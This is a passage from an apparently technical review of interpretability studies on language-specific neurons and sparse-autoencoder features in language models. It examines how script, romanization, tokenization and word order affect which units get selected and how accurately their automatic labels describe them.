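Detection has a more basic problem with language-specific features. SAE-LAPE selects features that are active in nearly every sentence of one language. If the inactive test sentences come mostly from other languages, the description "Hindi text" will score almost perfectly without identifying any cue. This may also be why the paper found that features with lower entropy tend to have better scores. Scoring "Hindi text" as a rival description and counting only the improvement over it would fix this. Fuzzing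 suits this comparison better, provided the highlighted words include inactive ones in Hindi sentences.

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, mentions two newer systems that address other weaknesses. PRISM, from 2025, writes several descriptions for one feature, and NeuronScope, from 2026, uses several language-model agents to work on neurons with multiple meanings. Either might do better on the layer 19 neuron that activates on English subjects and Portuguese verbs. Neither makes up for missing test material, though. Karne points out that earlier evaluations checked descriptions only on the kind of text they came from, not on the same content in another language or script.

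### Descriptions of output-language neurons

Arora and colleagues' experiment with 54 antonym prompts shows that a neuron's description can appear alongside a very strong statistic that does not support it. They estimated each neuron's contribution to the model's answer by multiplying its activation by the effect of a small change in that activation on the scores of the most likely next tokens. For each neuron, they then calculated an AUROC, the probability that the neuron contributes more on a randomly chosen prompt in one language than on one in another language.

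With six prompts per language, this amounts to comparing 6 prompts with 48. An AUROC of 1 means that all six have higher contributions than all 48, and 0 means that all six have lower ones. Either result is a perfect separation, while 0.5 is no better than chance. These are some of the neurons that separated one language perfectly:

| Prompts | Layer | Automatic description, shortened | AUROC | Average contribution, this language | Average contribution, others |
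|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 31 | Arabic grammatical forms and prefixes | 1.000 | 9.42% | 0.01% |
| Arabic | 31 | activation occurs after Arabic tokens | 1.000 | 3.16% | 0.00% |
| Arabic | 31 | Korean grammatical structures | 0.000 | −2.44% | −0.13% |
| German | 24 | Dutch articles and conjunctions | 1.000 | 1.49% | 0.00% |
| Russian | 31 | poor grammar, typographical errors | 1.000 | 2.73% | 0.00% |
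| Hindi | 31 | Hindi tokens involving conjunctions | 1.000 | 24.13% | 0.00% |
| English | 0 | tokens corresponding to "Answer" | 1.000 | 2.59% | 0.07% |

The AUROC measures how well the neuron's contribution separates the prompts, without using its description. A neuron described as responding to Korean therefore separates the Arabic prompts as perfectly as one described as responding to Arabic. Its contribution is negative, so it may lower the scores of the Arabic answers, but the description doesn't explain why a Korean cue should be present. The German neuron is easier to explain, since it could be responding to something common to Dutch and German. With no Dutch prompts in the set, such a neuron would separate German from the other eight languages.

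The English neuron could reach its perfect score by responding to a single word. The researchers began the model's reply to each English prompt with "Answer:". If they translated this word in the other prompts, a neuron that responds only to the English word "Answer" would have an AUROC of 1.

The first Arabic description is plausible as a linguistic cue, because Arabic attaches the article *al-*, "the", and some conjunctions and prepositions to the front of the following word, and a neuron could well respond to these prefixes. But the expected answers are adjectives such as *ṣaghīr*, "small", which need no prefix. Unless the model begins its answers with the article, prefixes don't explain why this neuron contributes so much to those answers. One could test the description by comparing the neuron's activation on the same Arabic nouns with and without *al-*, in otherwise identical sentences.

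Nearly every position in Arabic text comes after an Arabic token, so the description "activation occurs after Arabic tokens" fits both a neuron that detects Arabic input and one that responds to a prediction that the next token will be Arabic. It also fits a neuron that responds only after certain Arabic words.

Arora and colleagues found hundreds of neurons that strongly separate the languages. These neurons occur throughout the model but are most concentrated in the final layers. They found no neuron that controls the output language by itself, and suggest that each may handle a subcategory, such as producing words of one part of speech in one language. If so, many output-language neurons have narrow cues, and descriptions such as "Arabic text" are too broad. But the antonym prompts can't test this, since nearly all the expected answers are adjectives.

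### What the inspected SAE features respond to

Researchers find both narrow and very broad language-specific SAE features. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* reports that feature descriptions change gradually with depth in Llama 3.2 1B. Descriptions of early-layer features mention suffixes, word stems, function words and punctuation. Middle-layer descriptions concern phrases and clauses, and late-layer descriptions concern sentence structure, style and the flow of conversation.

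The paper follows one English sentence, about a songwriter named Hamilton, through the model. In layers 0 to 2, English features are active on the commas and on words such as "has", "been", "the" and "of". A feature in layer 4 is active on longer segments that form units of meaning. In layer 15, the last layer, features are active on almost the whole sentence.

The evidence for a cue is strongest in the early layers, where a feature is active on "the" but not on the noun beside it. When a feature is active on nearly every token, its active tokens include all the candidate cues, so they don't show which one matters. A language model may describe such a feature in abstract terms like "overall English structure". The apparent progress from simple to sophisticated cues could therefore be partly due to features in later layers being active on more of the sentence.

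Two English features in layer 15 have more specific descriptions. One is described as conversational and narrative fragments, and its examples include transcribed speech full of "uh" and "yeah". The other is described as formal and factual writing, with examples about classified reports and design reviews. All the displayed examples for both features come from XNLI, which mixes several genres. The features may well distinguish style, but "uh", capital letters and punctuation would separate many of these passages too. Useful near misses would be formal sentences with "uh" inserted and conversations with every "uh" removed.

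Some descriptions name a country: "Thailand" for a Thai feature in layer 5, and "Brazil" for a Portuguese one in layer 7. These names can only be part of the cue, as with the Korean features described in terms of King Sejong.

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, used SAEs for the residual stream instead of the feed-forward output. For each feature they took its average activation in one language, $\mu_L$, and subtracted the mean of its averages in the other languages:

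$$\nu_L = \mu_L - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{I \ne L}\mu_I$$

where $K$ is the number of languages. The features with the highest $\nu_L$ count as specific to language $L$.

One feature in layer 10 of Google's Gemma 2 2B has an average activation of 16.51 on Chinese, 4.69 on Japanese, 2.49 on Korean, 1.98 on Thai, 0.52 on Vietnamese, 0.18 on Arabic, and zero on English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. Its $\nu$ for Chinese is about 15.4, so "Chinese feature" is a reasonable label, but the smaller values are more informative about the cue. None of three possible cues accounts for the whole pattern alone. Shared characters could explain the activation on Japanese, but hardly on Korean or Thai. The absence of spaces between words could explain Japanese and Thai, but not Korean, which uses spaces. Words of Chinese origin are common in Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese, but they don't explain why Thai has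 a higher value than Vietnamese. The Korean and Thai tokens with the highest activation would be good ones to read first.

The label can also be too narrow. In six layers of the same model, the second-ranked French feature is also one of the top two Spanish features. Someone who read only its French passages could easily describe a cue as specific to French when Spanish has it too.

Deng and colleagues also tested whether the features respond to more than the current token. They had a language model write five simple sentences in each language, each ending in a noun, and replaced the noun with its equivalent in other languages. They then compared how strongly the features activated on the noun alone and on the same noun after the rest of the sentence. After a Spanish beginning, French and Korean nouns activated the Spanish feature more than they did alone, though less than Spanish nouns did.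 They also activated the feature for their own language less than they did alone. Both effects were greater in the deeper layers and greater for French nouns than for Korean ones.

The earlier text clearly matters, which is a good reason to read activating tokens in context. Its contribution is less clear, because comparing a noun alone with a noun in context changes both the presence of a context and its language. In a deep layer, the Spanish feature might also reflect a prediction that the text will continue in Spanish. Placing the French noun after a Korean beginning as well as a Spanish one would show whether the Spanish feature specifically needs Spanish context. The size of the effects is also uncertain, since there are five sentences per language.

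### Labels tested in Serbian

A description that works on new English text may fail on the same content in another language. Karne tested this with the two scripts of Serbian. A program can convert the Cyrillic text into Latin letters without changing the wording or meaning.

Karne used 300 sentences, each in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. Each version has a paraphrase and an unrelated partner sentence of similar length, which makes 3,600 texts in all. A language model wrote the paraphrases and native speakers checked them, correcting 4 percent in English, 9 percent in Russian and 29 percent in Serbian. Karne ran the texts through Gemma 3 27B, a larger and newer Google model, and recorded which residual-stream SAE features were active at the last token of each text.

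Some features respond to content in both English and Russian. Jaccard similarity, the number of features active in both texts divided by the number active in at least one, averaged 0.39 between an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and 0.13 between an English sentence and an unrelated Russian one. If each text has 22 active features, which is about the average in layer 31, the paraphrases share roughly 12 features and the unrelated sentences share 5. The similarity was 0.73 between the two scripts of Serbian and 0.50 between Cyrillic Serbian and Russian.

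For the second question, Karne took features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and looked up their automatic labels on Neuronpedia, a public directory of neurons and features. Labels about script, formatting or a particular language were excluded, which left labels such as "mice" and "political leaders". If such a label is right, the feature should be active on the same sentence in any language. The miss rate is the share of cases in which it wasn't:

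| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

In layer 53, features missed Serbian 30.1 percent of the time on average, compared with 7.3 percent for reworded English. A feature in layer 40, labelled "mice", was active on a sentence about diabetic mice in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic-script Serbian. Labels written by a different language model gave much the same result. In the smallest model tested, Gemma 3 1B, the miss rate in the last layer examined was 53.8 percent for Serbian and 5.9 percent for English.

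The factor of four is the largest difference for the 27B model and overstates the typical one. Serbian misses were only 1.4 times as common as English ones in layer 16, and about twice as common as Russian ones in layer 53. The selection also favours English and Russian, since every feature had to be active on an English and a Russian version of the sentence. Karne therefore treats the differences between languages as upper limits. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this bias. Misses were 1.35 times as common in Cyrillic as in Latin letters in layer 53, but about equally common in layer 16.

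Measuring only the last token also makes a miss harder to interpret. A feature labelled "mice" might be active on the Serbian word for mice in the middle of the sentence and inactive by the end. The label would then be right about the word, and the miss would show only that the feature didn't stay active. Recording activation at every token would distinguish this case from one where the label is wrong.

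Some labels were also poor descriptions of their features. Karne examined 60 misses by hand and judged that 92 percent of the labels fitted the feature's strongest examples at least partly, but that the labelled concept was present in only 58 percent of the missed sentences. For example, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" was active on an English sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. In such cases the label did not explain the activation even in English, so the miss in Serbian does not show that a correct label stopped working. The percentages are rough because one person made all the judgments and knew which script the feature had missed.

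The features still responded to much of the content in Serbian. In layer 53, they missed matching Serbian sentences 26 to 35 percent of the time, compared with about 95 percent for unrelated ones. Karne suggests that features are less reliable on forms that were rare in training. This fits the order of the miss rates, since English is far more common on the web than Russian, and Russian than Serbian. But the study didn't vary the training data, and the tokenizer could also contribute, because it splits Serbian words into more pieces in Cyrillic than in Latin letters. Karne found that this difference in splitting had little to do with how much the feature sets overlapped, but didn't report the same check for the misses.

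These results concern features labelled by content, but they also matter for selecting language-specific units. A feature that responds to political leaders but often fails to activate on mentions of them in Serbian will have a lower activation probability on Serbian than on English. If the difference is large enough, a statistical selection method could classify the feature as English-specific, even though it responds to a topic.

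They also limit what a label such as "Hindi conjunctions" can mean when all the examples behind it are in Devanagari. Such a label describes how the unit behaves on Hindi in that script, but not whether it responds to the same conjunctions in Latin letters. Karne proposes drawing the strongest examples from several languages and flagging units that behave differently on equivalent texts, but has not tested either measure. For a Hindi neuron, the equivalent texts should include romanized Hindi as well as translations.

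## Testing whether the cue is the script

To test whether a neuron responds to the script, one can write a sentence in two scripts, with the same words in the same order, and compare the neuron's activation on the two versions. If a Hindi neuron fires on the sentence in Devanagari but not in Latin letters, grammar and subject matter aren't enough to activate it. If it fires on both versions, it doesn't need Devanagari.

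Changing the alphabet also changes the spelling and tokens, and often produces text in a form the model has rarely seen. Any of these could stop a neuron from activating even if its cue has little to do with script.

### Converting the text

Most conversion programs work letter by letter. Verma and colleagues used the ICU transliterator, whose rules come from Unicode, the consortium that maintains the international standard for encoding characters. Its guidelines favour rules that need no knowledge of the language and that a program can reverse. For Devanagari and related scripts they follow ISO 15919, a standard that uses lines, dots and other diacritics to keep the original letters distinct. Hindi speakers spell many words differently when they type in Latin letters:

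| Hindi | Meaning | ISO 15919 | Diacritics removed | Common typed spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ने | subject marker | nē | ne | ne |
| में | in | mēṁ | mem | mein |
| शुरू | start | śurū | suru | shuru |
| योजना | scheme | yōjanā | yojana | yojana |

Removing the diacritics doesn't reliably give the everyday spelling. It turns ś and ṣ into s, but Hindi speakers usually type *sh* for both. If a model was trained on everyday spellings such as *mein* and *shuru*, a neuron that responds to Hindi words in Latin letters may well not activate on *mem* and *suru*.

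Karne similarly objects to romanization because models rarely encounter romanized text, so the conversion changes how natural the text is as well as its script. The objection is strong for ISO 15919 but weaker for everyday romanized Hindi, which is common online. A good test would include both. Everyday spellings are closer to what the model has learned but vary from writer to writer, while ISO 15919 applies the same rules to every word, so anyone can reproduce the result.

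Verma and colleagues also considered Dakshina, a collection whose romanization takes context into account, but used it only for supplementary analysis because its sentences don't match across languages. Testing a single Hindi neuron requires only the native-script and romanized versions of each Hindi sentence, not matching sentences in other languages.

Some scripts lose more information than Devanagari does when converted to Latin letters. Urdu writing leaves out most short vowels, so a letter-by-letter conversion leaves them out too. Many Chinese characters share a syllable, so their Latin versions become identical, especially without tone marks. In Japanese, the reading of a Chinese character depends on the word, and a program that ignores the language could give it a Mandarin reading, producing text that is neither Japanese nor Chinese.

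Changing the script also changes the tokens. Gemma 3 27B's tokenizer splits Karne's 300 Serbian sentences into an average of 45.0 tokens each in Cyrillic and 39.5 in Latin letters, compared with 26.3 for the English versions. Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) note in *The Latin Substrate* that the Llama 2 tokenizer has single tokens for Devanagari characters, while the Llama 3 tokenizer splits them into pieces made of bytes. Every Devanagari letter begins with one of two pairs of bytes. A neuron that responds to a token containing only such a pair would fire throughout Devanagari text and look like a script detector.

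Another control is to split the same Devanagari words into smaller tokens than the tokenizer would normally choose, for example one letter at a time. The script stays the same, so a neuron that responds to Devanagari in general should keep firing, while one that responds to particular common tokens should fire less.

### Selecting units from romanized text

Verma and colleagues ran their romanization experiment on about 1,000 sentences from FLORES+, a collection of translated sentences, in eleven languages. Nine use non-Latin scripts (Hindi, Marathi, Bengali, Urdu, Russian, Bulgarian, Japanese, Chinese and Korean), and the other two, English and Spanish, use Latin letters. The main results come from Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, and they repeated the comparison on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

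They selected language-specific units separately from text in native scripts, romanized text with diacritics and romanized text without diacritics. For neurons, they used LAPE with the usual cut-offs. For SAE features, they used SAE-LAPE but assigned a feature to a language only if its activation probability in that language was at least 80 percent of its highest, rather than the original method's 50 percent. They then calculated the Jaccard similarity between the resulting sets.

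For most languages, the native and romanized sets had a similarity below 0.3, for both neurons and SAE features. Spanish was the exception. The romanized sets had almost no overlap with the English set. Verma and colleagues conclude that romanized text occupies a region of the model separate from both the native script and English.

Jaccard similarity makes a partial overlap look small. If two sets of equal size have a similarity of 0.3, each shares 46 percent of its members with the other. Two random selections of 1 percent of a model's neurons would have a similarity of only about 0.005. The chance similarity would be higher if only a small share of the neurons passed the filter, but probably still well below 0.3. Verma and colleagues' term "near-disjoint" is therefore too strong for the higher values.

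The two romanized versions have the same script and words and differ only in diacritics. If Latin script were what mattered, they should yield nearly the same units. But their overlap was only slightly higher than the overlap between native and romanized text. This suggests that much of the change comes from spelling and tokens, or from instability in how the units are selected, rather than from the script.

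In Llama 3.2 1B, the similarity between native and romanized neurons rises to about 0.3 in the middle of the network, around layer 9 of 16. For SAE features, it stays low at every depth. The larger models also show only a slight rise in the middle layers. Overall similarity is about 0.25 in Llama 3 8B and 0.11 in Llama 3.2 1B. If the two sets being compared are equal in size, they share about 40 percent of their members in the 8B model and 20 percent in the 1B model.

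### How well the models read romanized text

A model that doesn't understand romanized Hindi has little reason to activate its Hindi neurons. Verma and colleagues therefore had the models translate native and romanized sentences into English, after eight examples. They scored the translations with BERTScore, which compares the word vectors of a translation with those of a reference translation. Higher scores are better:

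| Language | Llama 3.2 1B, native | Llama 3.2 1B, romanized | Llama 3 8B, native | Llama 3 8B, romanized | Gemma 2 9B, native | Gemma 2 9B, romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Bulgarian | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Hindi | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Chinese | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Urdu | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
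| Korean | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Japanese | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.19 |

Verma and colleagues argue that the larger models understand romanized text, so a lack of training can't explain the low overlap. The argument holds for Russian and Bulgarian, where the 8B and 9B models translate romanized text nearly as well as Cyrillic. It holds partly for Hindi. For Japanese, Korean and Urdu, the scores are so low that poor comprehension remains a good explanation.

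The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, provides the weakest evidence because it scores 0.14 on romanized Hindi, so it can hardly read the text used to identify its romanized Hindi units. Overlap increases from the 1B to the 8B model, which also fits the idea that unfamiliarity plays a part, since the larger model reads romanized text better. Russian in the 9B model provides the best evidence for Verma and colleagues' conclusion, because comprehension barely changes there.

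### How a neuron can leave the list without changing

Verma and colleagues romanized all nine non-Latin languages before repeating the selection, so the comparison languages changed along with Hindi. A neuron could therefore drop off the Hindi list because its response to Japanese had changed.

Consider three invented neurons and only four languages. Neuron A responds to syllables such as *ka*, *ne* and *ko*, in Devanagari or Latin letters, and keeps firing for a few tokens afterwards. These are function words in Hindi. They are also common syllables in Japanese, but the neuron doesn't respond to them in Japanese characters. Neuron B responds to Devanagari letters. Neuron C responds to Hindi words, more reliably in Devanagari than in Latin letters. Suppose the Hindi list requires a firing rate above 50 percent on Hindi and an entropy below 0.6 nats:

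| Neuron | Text | Hindi | Japanese | Russian | English | Entropy | On the Hindi list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | native | 60% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 0.40 | yes |
| A | romanized | 60% | 50% | 2% | 2% | 0.84 | no |
| B | native | 60% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 0.40 | yes |
| B | romanized | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 1.39 | no |
| C | native | 90% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 0.30 | yes |
| C | romanized | 55% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 0.43 | yes |

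The two lists have a Jaccard similarity of one third because C is on both, while A and B drop out of the second. But A fires on Hindi exactly as often as before, and C has lost more than a third of its activations. Only B should be called "script-bound", and comparing the lists doesn't distinguish it from A.

A neuron can also drop out of the selected set when none of its firing rates change. LAPE keeps a fixed 1 percent of neurons, so others with lower entropy can displace it. LAPE's firing-rate threshold, set at the 95th percentile, also changes with the text. If it rose from 50 to 55 percent when the script changed, a neuron that fires on 52 percent of Hindi tokens in both scripts would no longer pass.

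Verma and colleagues found that the neurons selected from romanized text tended to have higher activation probabilities and lower entropy, especially in Gemma 2 2B. A higher filter threshold would have this effect, but the rates also shifted among neurons selected both times, so romanization seems to change how often some neurons fire. This is close to a direct comparison, though it covers only those neurons.

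SAE-LAPE's fixed requirements cause a similar problem when the tokenizer splits romanized words into more pieces. For example, a Hindi sentence might take 30 tokens in Devanagari and 45 in Latin letters. A feature active on four tokens in either script would then be active on 13 percent of the tokens in Devanagari but only 9 percent in Latin letters, below the required 10 percent.

Spanish provides a check because converting it to Latin letters leaves the text essentially unchanged, as long as the diacritics stay. A Spanish neuron can therefore leave the list only because the other languages have changed, so the gap between the Spanish similarity and 1 measures the effect of re-selection. A second check would be to select units from two different samples of native text. The similarity between the two sets of units would be a realistic upper limit for the comparison with romanized text.

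The low overlap with English may be largely due to the different sizes of the neuron sets. In the counts for 21 languages in Llama 3.1 8B, Hindi had 781 neurons and English had 61. Even if all 61 were also Hindi neurons, the similarity would be only 0.08. LAPE also discards neurons that respond to Latin letters in general, because after romanization they fire on all eleven languages. Romanized Hindi and English could share thousands of these neurons, and none would appear on either list.

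### Measuring the same neurons on both texts

The remedy is to select Hindi neurons once, keep the list fixed, and record each neuron's activation on both versions of every sentence. The tokens differ between versions, so activations have to be compared by word. For each word, a researcher can take the neuron's highest activation across the word's tokens and check whether it is above the threshold in both scripts.

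A test of whether a neuron depends on script should count both the activations it keeps when Hindi words are romanized and the ones it gains. Suppose a neuron fires on 400 of 1,000 Hindi words in Devanagari and on 360 of those 400 in Latin letters, keeping 90 percent of its activations. If it also fires on 540 of the other 600 words in Latin letters, its rate there is 90 percent too, so it no longer distinguishes the words it responded to in Devanagari. If it fires on only 30 of the 600, the evidence that it is independent of script is far more convincing. The test should also include romanized Russian and ordinary English, to show whether the neuron still fires more often on Hindi.

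This approach gives a result for each neuron, whereas a comparison of lists gives one number for the whole set. It can also reveal mixed cases, such as a neuron that keeps firing on *ne* and *ka*, whose Latin spellings are common, but stops firing on *yōjanā*. Averages over the text would suggest that this neuron depends partly on script, when it actually depends on whether it has learned a particular spelling.

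Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues compared 900 FLORES sentences in Hindi and Arabic, each in its native script and in a romanized form, though they looked at a layer's whole vector rather than single neurons. For each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, they averaged the vectors over each sentence and measured the cosine similarity between the two versions, which is 1 if the averages point in the same direction. They also trained a linear classifier to tell the scripts apart.

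The similarity fell with depth, and the classifier improved from near chance to near perfect in the later layers. The poor early performance is surprising, since the two versions have almost no tokens in common and should be easy to tell apart. The later improvement is easier to explain, because the model is preparing the next token in those layers and has to choose a script. Gurgurov and colleagues found attention heads in late layers that help choose the output script.

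For a late neuron, romanization therefore changes both the letters the model has just read and the letters it expects next. A neuron that promotes Devanagari tokens will stop firing on romanized Hindi because the model expects more Latin letters. An English instruction to write the Hindi word *pānī* ("water") in Devanagari can separate the two. Just before the answer, every letter the model has read is Latin, but the next one should be Devanagari. A neuron that fires at that point responds to the script that comes next.

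When Gurgurov and colleagues had Llama 2 13B convert the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari, they read out the token the model would produce at each layer. Pieces of the word in Latin letters appeared from about layer 20, before the Devanagari ones. The same happened, at varying rates, when the model converted Malayalam into Arabic, Telugu, Cyrillic and Greek letters. So a neuron in these layers could respond to a word's Latin form even when neither the input nor the output contains Latin letters.

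### One language, two alphabets

Serbian avoids the problem of artificial spelling because it is written in two alphabets. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026), an earlier and smaller study than the one on labels, compared 30 short sentences in both alphabets. Each came with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence. Google Translate translated the sentences from English into Serbian, a program converted the Cyrillic into Latin letters, and a language model checked the translations.

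Karne ran the sentences through five Gemma 3 models, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and recorded all the SAE features active at the last token of each sentence. Averaged over the models and three or four layers in each, the same sentence in the two alphabets had a Jaccard similarity of 0.58. For unrelated Serbian sentences in different alphabets it was 0.28, and for a Serbian sentence and an unrelated English one it was 0.19. The results vary considerably with model size (where a row combines two measurements, the values are averages):

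| Sentences compared | 270M | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same Serbian sentence, different alphabets | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Serbian paraphrases, same alphabet | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Unrelated Serbian sentences, same alphabet | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Unrelated Serbian sentences, different alphabets | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
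| Unrelated Serbian and English sentences | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

Karne concludes that changing the alphabet alters the features less than rewording the sentence does. This is true of the models with 4B parameters or more. In the 1B model the two changes have about the same effect, and in the smallest model changing the alphabet has the larger effect.

Unrelated sentences give the clearest evidence about script. If many features responded to Cyrillic letters, two unrelated Serbian sentences would share more features when both were in Cyrillic than when one was in Latin script. This happens in the 270M model, but in the 27B model the similarity is 0.21 in both cases. Serbian and English sentences have a somewhat lower similarity of 0.16. This suggests that in the largest model, few of the features active at the last token respond to the alphabet itself, and rather more respond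 to Serbian in either alphabet.

Comparing features only at the last token weakens this conclusion. If the sentences end in a full stop, the last token is the same in both alphabets. The comparison would then miss any feature that is active only on Cyrillic letters. The identical token may also increase the similarity of all the pairs, related or not. The later study with 300 sentences probably has the same weakness, although its similarity of 0.73 between the alphabets confirms that most of the features active at the last token are shared.

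In the later study, Karne supports the claim that tokenization matters little with a correlation of −0.17 between the difference in token counts and the similarity of the features, which accounts for about 3 percent of the variation. But token counts don't show which tokens changed. Nearly all the tokens that contain letters change in every sentence, so a correlation across sentences can't measure the effect of replacing them.

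### Whether the two studies conflict

Verma and colleagues report that script separates representations, and Karne reports that features are largely independent of script. The contradiction mostly disappears once one looks at what they measured:

| | Verma and colleagues | Karne |
|---|---|---|
| Units | language-specific neurons and features | all features active at the last token |
| Comparison | units selected again for each script | same features recorded on both texts |
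| Second script | mostly machine romanization | an alphabet in everyday use |
| Baseline | overlap with English | unrelated sentences |

Suppose a Serbian sentence activates 50 features in each alphabet, and 37 are the same. The similarity is the 37 shared features divided by the 63 distinct features, or 0.59. If five of the 50 features in each version are specific to Serbian, all five could be among the 13 that change with the alphabet. The language-specific features would then have a similarity of zero, even though most features are shared. The other 45 features in each version represent content, sentence structure and punctuation, and there is no reason for most of them to depend on the alphabet.

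Karne's results therefore don't refute the claim that language-specific units depend on script, but they count against the broader claim by Verma and colleagues that models process different scripts in disjoint subspaces. Units chosen for their preference for one language can't show how the model handles text as a whole.

The two results also have to be read against different baselines. Karne's 0.58 is about twice the similarity of unrelated sentences. Verma and colleagues compare 0.25 in Llama 3 8B with about 0.60 after shuffling the words, which suggests that re-selection alone doesn't destroy the overlap. But the shuffling experiment used more text and a different set of languages, so 0.25 and 0.60 are only roughly comparable.

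The models are probably not the main reason for the difference. In the later study, Karne repeated the comparison of feature sets on Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of one of Verma and colleagues' models, and found the same general pattern. Which part of the model the researchers examined may matter more. Karne's SAEs in that study describe the residual stream, while Verma and colleagues examined the feed-forward networks. Depth matters too. In Gemma 3 27B, the feature overlap between the two Serbian alphabets stays high through most of the network and drops sharply near the output. Language-specific neurons are often concentrated in late layers, so they may depend on script much more than the average feature does.

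A combined experiment could settle whether the cue is the script for Serbian. Researchers would select Serbian neurons using a mixture of Cyrillic and Latin text, leave the text for other languages unchanged, and record the activations of those neurons on each word of Karne's 300 sentences in both alphabets. The mixture keeps the selection from favouring neurons that respond to only one alphabet.

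### English in Devanagari

Romanization shows what happens when Hindi loses its script. The reverse control keeps the script and removes Hindi, for example by writing English in Devanagari. Verma and colleagues didn't include such a condition, but a claim that a neuron responds to script needs one. Three possible cues predict different results:

| Text | Devanagari letters | Hindi words in any spelling | Hindi words in Devanagari |
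|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi in Devanagari | fires | fires | fires |
| Hindi in Latin letters | silent | fires | silent |
| English in Devanagari | fires | silent | silent |
| English in Latin letters | silent | silent | silent |

Without the third row, a neuron that responds to Devanagari letters looks the same as one that responds to Hindi words in their usual spelling, because both stop responding when the text is romanized. Many of the units that Verma and colleagues call script-bound could be of the second kind, and so respond to vocabulary as well as script.

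Letter-by-letter rules for converting text to another script work badly for English because its spelling doesn't predict its pronunciation. Unicode's guidelines give the example of *grove*, *move* and *love*, which end in the same letters but sound different. It is better to write English by sound, as Hindi newspapers do with English names. "The children were asleep" becomes द चिल्ड्रन वर अस्लीप, *da childran var aslīp*.

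Hindi has also borrowed many English words, including *train*, *school* and *minister*. A neuron that responds to Hindi vocabulary could fire on these even in an English sentence, so the test sentences should not include them.

Other Indian languages are easier to convert. Indian scripts mostly have corresponding letters, and Unicode provides rules for converting between them, so a program can write Telugu, a southern Indian language unrelated to Hindi, in Devanagari with few distortions. Telugu and Hindi share many words from Sanskrit, however, and researchers again have to avoid these or analyse them separately. Marathi and Nepali need no conversion, but they also share many words with Hindi. Invented words in Devanagari avoid real vocabulary altogether but are even less natural.

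A neuron that doesn't activate is as hard to interpret here as with Bodo, because the tokenizer may split the unusual letter combinations into tokens that are rare in Hindi. Counting the tokens that the converted text shares with ordinary Hindi, and checking the neuron on those tokens separately, would help identify such cases.

After several words in Devanagari, the model may predict that Hindi will follow, and a neuron in a late layer could be responding to that prediction rather than to the script. Using short texts and testing words near the beginning reduces this problem, as does checking which next token the model assigns the highest probability.

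Real neurons will rarely match a column of the table exactly. Suppose one fires on 60 percent of words in ordinary Hindi, 5 percent in romanized Hindi, 45 percent in English written in Devanagari and 2 percent in ordinary English. Devanagari raises the rate by 43 percentage points for English and by 55 for Hindi. The neuron responds mainly to the script, but it fires more when the words in Devanagari are Hindi. If its rate on English in Devanagari were 6 percent instead, the script would have almost no effect by itself, and the neuron would fire often only on Hindi in Devanagari. Romanizing Hindi would lower the rate from 60 to 5 percent in both cases.

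## Testing whether the cue is words or word order

Romanization changes the script and keeps the words in order. Shuffling keeps the script and the words but destroys the order. The sentence about the chief minister might become:

शुरू दिल्ली नई ने कीं में मुख्यमंत्री योजनाएँ।

*Śurū Dillī naī ne kī̃ mẽ mukhyamantrī yojnāẽ.*

Changing the word order leaves the Devanagari script, *ne*, the plural ending of *yojnāẽ* and the topic of Indian politics in place, so a neuron that responds to any of these should fire about as much as before. A neuron that depends on the verb coming at the end, or on the word for "in" coming directly after its noun, should mostly stop firing.

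### The shuffling experiment

Verma and colleagues shuffled the words in text from three datasets. For each language, they used 1,000 examples from XNLI (ten languages), 1,000 from PAWS-X (seven) and 997 from FLORES+ (more than fifteen). They selected language-specific neurons and SAE features from the original text, then again from the shuffled text with the same settings, and compared the two sets.

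In Llama 3.2 1B, the Jaccard similarity was often above 0.7 for Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Korean and the languages written in Cyrillic, whereas romanization had mostly left it below 0.3. Two sets of equal size with a similarity of 0.7 share 82 percent of their members. For neurons, the similarity was moderate to high in every language.

For SAE features, it was lower in several languages written in Latin letters. Verma and colleagues suggest that some of these features depend on which words stand next to each other. Their 80 percent rule for assigning features to languages could also explain the result. Suppose a feature is active on 20 percent of Spanish tokens and 15.5 percent of French ones. The French figure is less than 80 percent of the Spanish one, so the feature is specific to Spanish. If shuffling raises the French figure to 16.5 percent, the feature is assigned to both languages,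 although its activity has hardly changed. A feature for Thai letters is not so close to the threshold, because no other language activates it nearly as often.

Gemma 2 2B shows no comparable drop, so the effect isn't a general property of languages written in Latin letters. But the selection yielded few features for some languages in Gemma, which makes its similarities less reliable.

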